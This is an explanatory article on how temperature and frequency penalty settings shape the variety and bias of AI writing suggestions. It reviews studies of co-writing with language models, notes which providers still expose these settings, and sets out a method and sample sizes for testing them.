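A writer who gets five suggestions instead of one has more to choose from only if the suggestions differ. Suppose the model can continue a story with a storm or a letter, and the odds at T = 1 are 60 to 40. If we treat this as a single choice in each suggestion, the odds rule gives a 54% chance that all five will be the same at T = 0.2, but only a 9% chance at T = 0.9. The writer is therefore more likely to see both options at the higher temperature, even if they usually choose the storm.

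Choosing among suggestions also removes much of the damage that a high temperature does. If 30% of suggestions contained a nonsense word, all five would contain one only about once in 400 requests. A writer can therefore use a temperature that would ruin a long text generated unsupervised, but has to read more bad suggestions.

The frequency penalty is based on much less text. It counts only the words in the current reply, not those in the essay so far, and in CoAuthor each reply was a suggestion of about a sentence. Few words other than "the", "and" and pronouns occur twice in a sentence, so the penalty can hardly widen the vocabulary of the finished essay.

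The writer's own words further weaken the effect of both settings on the finished text. In the median CoAuthor session, the person wrote 76% of the characters. Suppose that in such a session the writer and the model used loaded words at the same rate, and a higher temperature then doubled the model's rate. If the writer accepted the suggestions without noticing the change, the rate in the finished text would rise by only about 24%.

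The effect on variety across texts is even weaker. If the model wrote 24% of each of two essays, and someone picked a random passage from each, both passages would come from the model only about 6% of the time. A setting that made the model's passages less alike would have little direct effect on the other 94% of comparisons.

This calculation assumes that the suggestions don't change what people write themselves, which may be wrong. If a suggestion introduces a nurse as "she", the writer will probably keep using "she" for the rest of the story. The keystroke log would record all those later pronouns as the person's own writing, although the nurse's gender came from the model's suggestion.

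### Accepting suggestions and revising them

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays*, used CoAuthor to study how what writers do with suggestions affects the finished text. They looked at three behaviours: requesting suggestions without accepting any, accepting them unchanged, and accepting and then revising them. For each behaviour, they split the sessions at the median and estimated how the texts would have differed if every writer had been in the upper half instead of the lower half.

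The study measured four outcomes: Advanced Guiraud, which is higher when a text uses more uncommon words; the mean number of words per T-unit; semantic overlap, or how closely the parts of a text are connected in meaning; and the GenBit score for gendered associations.

| Behaviour | Advanced Guiraud | Length of T-unit | Semantic overlap | GenBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting without accepting | −0.065 | −0.236 | +0.001 | −0.163 |
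| Accepting unchanged | −0.086 | −0.869 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Accepting and revising | +0.102 | +0.963 | +0.008 | −0.013 |

The clearest result is that frequently accepting the model's text unchanged was associated with T-units (main clauses with their subordinate clauses) 0.87 words shorter, while frequently revising it was associated with T-units 0.96 words longer.

These two findings are probably one. Yang and colleagues measured the second behaviour as the share of accepted suggestions that the writer left unchanged, and the third appears to be the remaining share. A writer who revises 80% of the suggestions they accept leaves 20% unchanged. This would explain why the estimates for the first three outcomes are near mirror images.

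It also casts doubt on the results for bias. If one behaviour is the reverse of the other, they can't both reduce bias, yet both estimates are negative. The true effect is most likely close to zero. When Yang and colleagues checked their method by adding a random variable unrelated to the writing, the two estimates moved from −0.012 to −0.007 and from −0.013 to −0.017. These shifts are several times the gap of 0.001 between the original estimates, so the results give little support to their suggestion that revising reduces bias slightly more than accepting text unchanged.

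They also conclude that people introduce gender bias when they write on their own, and that a model's text can reduce it. But everyone in CoAuthor had access to suggestions, so no group wrote alone. The largest reduction in bias, 0.163, was for writers who often requested suggestions without accepting them. Reading the suggestions may have influenced these writers, but the result is weak evidence that including the model's text makes an essay less biased.

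It is also uncertain whether revision itself lengthens T-units. The estimates adjust for genre, topic, native language, temperature and frequency penalty, but not for the individual writer. Each person wrote about 23 texts on average, and a skilled writer may revise more and write longer clauses. Cheng and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for nearly half of the remaining variation on the scale from seeking suggestions to writing one's own text. Every estimate passed the three checks that Yang and colleagues ran, but those checks could not detect differences in skill that the data don't record.

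### A contradictory result on frequency penalty and bias

Yang and colleagues also report that when the frequency penalty was low, accepting suggestions unchanged may have made essays less biased. They suggest that a low penalty leads to a less varied vocabulary, which is less likely to include biased terms.

The researchers accounted for the settings as background variables when they estimated the effect of the writer's behaviour, so this result doesn't come from a direct comparison of low and high penalties. For every session, they first estimated how much accepting suggestions unchanged would alter the GenBit score. They then calculated how far each background variable had pushed that estimate up or down, and plotted one dot per session, coloured by the variable's value. They recorded a trend where most dots of one colour lay on the same side of the chart. Three of the researchers checked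 these judgements by eye, but the team didn't report the size of the trends or test them for significance.

Their summary table contradicts their text. The table uses a star to mark any trend that runs against the average effect. Accepting suggestions unchanged slightly reduced bias on average, so the star on the entry for a low penalty implies that it made essays more biased at that setting. The entry for a high penalty has no star and shows a drop in bias.

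The table is more likely to be right because it agrees with the other trends in the results section. The paper also confuses the settings elsewhere. Its results link revising suggestions at a low frequency penalty to less complex sentences, but its discussion attributes the same finding to a low temperature.

Correcting the direction doesn't make the finding reliable. At least one of the extreme penalties, 0 or 1, was apparently used in only one genre. Stories usually have more characters than essays, and so more pronouns for GenBit to count. When a penalty was used only with certain temperatures and in one genre, a graph can't show which of the three is responsible.

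The proposed explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the penalty works. A biased word is as available at a penalty of 1 as at 0, unless the same suggestion has already used it. A high penalty could discourage a second "she" in one sentence, which might alter the GenBit score slightly, but it would do so by changing how often gendered words occur, not how varied the rest of the vocabulary is.

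Another problem with GenBit is that it is meant for whole datasets, but this analysis needed a score for each text. In a text of a few hundred words, most of the words near a gendered term occur only once, so many of them will look gendered by chance.

### The same settings on two models

Padmakumar and He kept the settings the same and changed the model. They hired 38 writers, all native English speakers, to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a person wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. The researchers randomised the order and the topics and collected 100 essays of each kind.

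Both models ran at a temperature of 0.9 and a frequency penalty of 0.5. Padmakumar and He chose this fairly random setting because less random sampling could itself have reduced variety. Each request produced five suggestions. Writers had to make at least five requests per essay but didn't have to accept any of the suggestions.

People used the two models almost equally. They accepted a suggestion after about 70% of requests with each, and the base model supplied 36% of the characters in the finished essays, compared with 32% for the tuned model. To compare ideas as well as wording, the researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points.

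| Measure | Written alone | With the base model | With the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' key points, from 0 to 1 | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points, by one of four thresholds | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Only the tuned model made the essays significantly more alike. The increase looks small, but the model wrote just a third of the text, so two passages picked at random from different essays would both come from it about one time in ten.

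The similarity came from the models' suggestions. The five suggestions that the base model gave for a single request had an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the tuned model. Many of the repeated phrases came from the wording of the topic. For example, "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the essays written with the tuned model. The phrases that people wrote themselves were no more repetitive with either model than without one.

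A temperature of 0.9 and a moderate penalty therefore weren't enough to prevent the loss of variety. This is expected given the lopsided choices of tuned models, but the experiment doesn't show how much temperature matters, because it used only one temperature. The models may also have differed in ways other than their tuning.

One of the statistical tests probably overstates the certainty because it treats the similarity scores of different essays as independent. Each score depends on all the other essays on the same topic, so one unusual essay lowers the scores of the other nine. The drop in distinct key points is better supported. The researchers checked it with a permutation test, which estimates how often randomly shuffling the labels would produce a difference that large. The drop also held at all four thresholds for deciding when two key points are the same.

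### Suggestions that change the topic

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that a model can affect even the sentences that people write themselves. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society, and analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. In both studies, the researchers instructed a GPT-3 assistant to argue one side, and it offered text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. In the earlier experiment, 423 people had an assistant that favoured social media, 406 had one that criticised it, and 462 wrote without help.

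The interviewees watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking. Many said that suggestions appeared while they were still forming an idea, and that they stopped to decide whether they agreed. If they did, they tended to accept the suggestion and add examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's positive tone and argued against its suggestions, but still wrote about the topics in them.

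Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because the writer starts by responding to someone else's idea instead of searching their own memory for one. People felt in control throughout, since they could reject or edit anything, but they could only choose among the ideas the assistant showed them.

In the larger experiment, the researchers sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. The critical assistant often raised addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people who used it wrote more about these than people without an assistant. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of the finished essays. The topic still made up 7.5% of the text that people typed themselves.

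Someone who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times higher odds of including that topic in the essay than someone who saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis excluded text accepted from the suggestions. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished essay, or about two more when counting only words the person had written.

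These figures may exaggerate the model's influence, because the assistant continued whatever the person was writing. Someone who had already started writing about loneliness would therefore get more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups avoids this problem, since the researchers, not the writers, decided which side the assistant took. It shows that the assistant's stance changed the mix of topics, but it doesn't show how much of the change in people's own sentences was due to any single suggestion.

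This need not conflict with Padmakumar and He's finding that the text their writers contributed seemed unaffected. They measured repeated phrases and the similarity between key points, and their models weren't told to take a side. They also compared people's own key points only between the two models, not with those of people writing alone, so they would have missed the effect if both models had steered writers towards the same kinds of idea. A person can also take a topic from a suggestion and discuss it in words that nobody else uses.

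This kind of influence would be hard to remove by adjusting the settings. A higher temperature might change "addiction" to "dependence" or bring in a different example, but a model strongly biased toward certain topics would still write about them. A frequency penalty wouldn't prevent the same topic from returning. The analysis of the 1,291 sessions can't confirm this because it compared stances, not settings. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary assistant would probably shift topics less.

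In the average session with an assistant, about 31% of the essay was accepted text, but people finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of those 250 seconds. If a higher temperature made suggestions more varied but more often useless, reading them could use up the time saved.

### When the model rewrites the whole text

When a writer asks a model to polish a finished draft, the ideas are still the writer's, but the model generates every word of the new version. Without the writer's own wording mixed in, any tendency in the model's word choice can affect the whole text.

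Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this on 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all predating ChatGPT's release. Three tuned models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, rewrote the texts. The meaning changed little, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

The researchers gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and measured how widely the scores varied. Lower variance means that the texts had become more alike in complexity, whether or not they were simpler on average. These are the changes in variance for two of the prompts:

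| Model and request | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| GPT-3.5, correct the grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, correct the grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, correct the grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, although the drop for stories that Gemini rephrased wasn't statistically significant. Even asking a model to correct the grammar usually made the texts more alike. The exception was Llama 3, whose corrected abstracts varied more than the originals. Because the result depends on the model and the kind of text, a single percentage for "AI rewriting" would hide these differences.

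Texts also lost some signs of who wrote them. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age group, gender, political affiliation and personality from people's original texts, then applied the same programs to the rewritten versions. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
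|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |

Rewriting removed about 85% of the program's advantage over guessing for age group, about 36% for gender, and about 42% for political affiliation. Some writers may welcome this because it makes them harder for a stranger to profile.

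The errors were also biased. After GPT-3.5 rewrote a text, the programs were more likely to attribute it to someone older, male, a Democrat or low in empathy. This resembles group skew, but it concerns the apparent author rather than the people in the text. For example, a program could attribute a story about a woman to a male author even if the rewrite kept every "she".

The programs may make the loss of personal style look larger than it is. They learned their cues from original texts, and a rewritten text might express the same trait through different cues. For example, a model might replace a young writer's slang with short, informal sentences, and a program that relies on slang to estimate age would miss the new cue. Training new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the writers had survived.

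Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same narrowing in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. They tracked the variance of writing complexity from 2018 to late 2023 for the news and to late 2024 for the others. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began trending downward in the stories and the news, and its existing decline in the abstracts steepened. Only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop.

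The link to AI use is less certain. For stories and abstracts, the estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance, but for news articles it didn't. The test on stories used values from each of the previous 20 months, which is a lot to fit with only 83 months of data. Over the same period, people may also have changed how they write, or different people may have started posting.

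## Which settings a writer can still change, and how to test them

As of December 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let writers set the temperature. Some of their smaller or older models still do, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) can change both temperature and frequency penalty. Measuring how either setting changes a tool's suggestions usually takes hundreds of texts.

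### What each provider allows

A program can specify both settings when it sends a request to a model through a programming interface, or API. Chat apps such as ChatGPT have generally not let users change either one, so the restrictions mainly affect people who build writing tools.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported on the company's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An earlier model, GPT-5 nano, also limited temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer posted an error message showing that the model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and allowed only 1.

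According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set a temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only if they turn off reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers can't set a temperature on them. OpenAI recommends Terra for drafting and revising text, so a writing tool can still set the temperature on a current model, but it must do without reasoning, which is on by default.

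It is less clear whether writers can still set the frequency penalty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main interfaces, still lists the penalty, with a range from −2 to 2, but notes that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Neither GPT-6 guide mentions the penalty, so a developer has to send a trial request to find out whether GPT-6 accepts it. According to the reference, the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models that Martínez and colleagues tested, was 23 October 2026, and the date for GPT-5 is 11 December. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first and accept a temperature setting, have no shutdown date yet.

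Anthropic has gone further, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, warning that some values cause an error. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, the previous version requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject temperatures other than 1. Writers using these models therefore get whatever variety remains after the models are tuned.

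Six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still accept a temperature setting. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that using it may remove the watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. The watermark presumably depends on the random choice of tokens, which temperature alters. Anthropic doesn't give the loss of the watermark as a reason for removing the setting from newer models. The six older models are also being phased out. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, was due to retire from Anthropic's own API on 30 November, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes*.

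The migration guides list the settings to remove but don't give reasons. In place of those settings, both companies offer prompting advice and a control for how much the model reasons. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may use the same phrases in different sessions, and suggests a prompt that bans a list of stock phrases. A frequency penalty couldn't prevent repetition across sessions because its count restarts with every reply.

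Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google Cloud warns that the available settings may differ by model. A developer who wants to use Gemini 4 should therefore test the temperature setting on that model before building a tool that depends on it.

Writers have the most freedom over settings with open-weight models. If the software that picks the tokens runs on the writer's own computer, no provider can remove the settings. Some companies that host such models also offer these settings. Regolo's *Response parameters* includes a sample request to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a temperature of 0.8, a frequency penalty of 0.3 and a presence penalty of 0.4. Mistral AI's *Chat Endpoints* also lists a frequency penalty and describes it as a way to promote diversity, which is accurate only for the words within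 one reply.

### Checking that the setting works

A temperature slider may have no effect. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The text still varies from one request to the next, so a user who moves the slider may think it caused the differences.

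A writer can quickly check whether the temperature setting works by asking for a random digit twenty times at the lowest temperature and twenty times at the highest, in a new conversation each time. If it works, the first twenty answers should be nearly all the same and the second twenty more mixed. If both sets are equally mixed, the software probably isn't applying the setting. If both consist entirely of 7s, the model may favor 7 too strongly for temperature to change the answer, and a question with several likely answers, such as a name for a cat, would make a better check.

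### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison changes one setting and keeps everything else the same, including the prompt, requested length, truncation and model. The model can change even when its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that "chat-latest", a name that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT, switched to a new version on 7 October and again on 24 November. A test that used this name for T = 0.5 one week and T = 1 the next might have compared two models. Using a dated version avoids this, as does alternating between the settings throughout the test.

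The writer needs to generate each text separately from the same prompt. Asking for ten texts in one reply doesn't work, because the earlier texts can influence the later ones. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 separate answers to one request, where the model supports it.

The tester should write down a rule for discarding broken text before looking at any results. For example, the rule could discard a text if it stops in mid-sentence or if more than 2% of its words, excluding names, are missing from a large dictionary. The tester should also report how many texts were discarded at each setting. At temperatures where models begin to invent words, a third of the texts can be ruined, and the remaining two-thirds then no longer represent what a user of the tool would see.

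The remaining texts get four separate scores:

| Property | Possible score | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Within-text variety | MATTR with a 50-word window, averaged over the texts | Invented words raise it |
| Across-text variety | How often two texts picked at random give the character the same name | Names are only one sign of similarity, so compare openings or plots too |
| Group skew | Share of main characters who are men | Choose the target share first, and count characters of unstated gender separately |
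| Loaded language | Share of texts with a word from a list of demeaning words | Someone has to read the matches in context |

A combined score would hide any trade-offs between them.

The score for shared names needs extra care because it compares pairs of texts. A set of 350 texts has 61,075 pairs, but each text appears in 349 of them, so there are still only 350 independent pieces of evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw 350 texts at random from the set, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this a thousand times. The spread of those scores shows how much the result could vary by chance.

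### How many texts to draw

If 70% of the characters are men at one setting and 60% at another, ten texts from the second setting would contain at least as many men as ten from the first about 40% of the time. A tester could easily conclude that the change had no effect or made the bias worse.

The usual formula for the number of texts needed at each setting is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

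Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares at the two settings. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For shares of 70% and 60%, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24), or 3.53, and the bottom is 0.01, so the test needs 353 texts at each setting.

| True shares | Texts per setting |
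|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,372 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many texts. The last two rows are typical of loaded language, which may appear in only a few texts in a hundred. A test with 350 texts per setting has a fair chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, but would almost certainly miss a rise from 5% to 6%.

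Generating two sets of 353 texts, at about 200 tokens each, would cost around 7 cents at GPT-6 Luna's launch price of $0.50 per million output tokens. Reading and scoring them takes most of the effort.

These numbers are for a test with one prompt and one main measure. A tester who compares all four scores at the 5% level has up to about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the setting has no effect. The simplest precaution is to name the most important score in advance and treat changes in the other three as warnings to follow up. Each prompt also needs its own sample, because opposite changes in different prompts can cancel out in a pooled average.

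### A tool that suggests characters

Suppose a company makes a writing tool with a button that suggests a character. Users complain that the ship's engineers it suggests are all very similar men. The tool runs an open-weight model through vLLM at T = 0.5 with no penalty. Its prompt asks for a 150-word sketch of a ship's engineer and doesn't mention gender.

The team decides that its main measure will be the share of men, and that it wants this share closer to half. It will reject any setting that ruins more than 3% of the sketches or doubles the share with loaded language. It then generates 400 sketches at each of three settings, which leaves a margin for broken ones. One set uses the current setting, one raises the temperature to 1, and one keeps T = 0.5 but adds a frequency penalty of 0.2. These results are illustrative:

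| | Current setting | T = 1 | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable sketches out of 400 | 397 | 390 | 396 |
| Male characters | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Two random sketches share a first name | 22% | 9% | 21% |
| Average MATTR | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sketches with a loaded word | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Sketches that use one descriptive word three times or more | 2% | 2% | 1% |

This result would justify raising the temperature. The share of men fell by 10 percentage points, and allowing for the margin of error, the true drop is probably between about 3 and 17 points. A 10-point drop is also about what the odds rule predicts for a single choice when the temperature doubles from 0.5 to 1. The names became much more varied, and only 2.5% of the sketches were broken.

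The 1-point rise in loaded language has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true share at T = 1 could be as high as 9%. Even then the share would not have doubled, but someone should read the flagged sketches before the company makes the change.

The penalty raised MATTR, but only 2% of the original sketches overused a descriptive word, so there was almost no overuse to correct. The penalty is also stronger than it looks. At T = 0.5, it cuts the odds of "her" to about a seventh after the word has appeared five times.

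A small penalty would make sense if the complaint is about repetition within a sketch. Suppose 20% of the sketches used a word such as "weathered" three times, and the penalty cut that to 5%. The team could then show readers pairs of sketches, without telling them which setting produced which, and ask them to look for missing commas and odd substitutes for names. If readers found no more of these with the penalty than without it, the company could keep the penalty.

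If the model's preference were stronger, neither setting would be worth changing. If 99.9% of the engineers were men at T = 0.5, the odds rule predicts about 97% at T = 1. With 400 sketches at each setting, that drop would probably be statistically significant, but someone who generated ten sketches would still usually see ten men. A drop from 22% to 21% in how often two random sketches share a first name wouldn't justify changing the temperature either.

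In these cases the tool can pick a gender at random before each request and put it in the prompt, which gives an even split on average at any temperature. If the company in the main example wants half the engineers to be women, this would also be the better remedy there, because T = 1 still leaves 60% men and no higher temperature would bring a single choice all the way to half. The same method works for a character's age, temperament or home town. Another option is to ask for several sketches in one reply.

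The company should repeat the comparison on the sketches that users keep, after any revisions, since those are what ends up in their novels.

A writer who has only a chat app can compare two prompts in the same way, by opening a new conversation for each text and turning off any memory of earlier chats. A comparison done by hand can detect only large differences. About two dozen texts per prompt are enough to tell a 70% share of men from a 30% share, and changing the prompt can easily have an effect that large.
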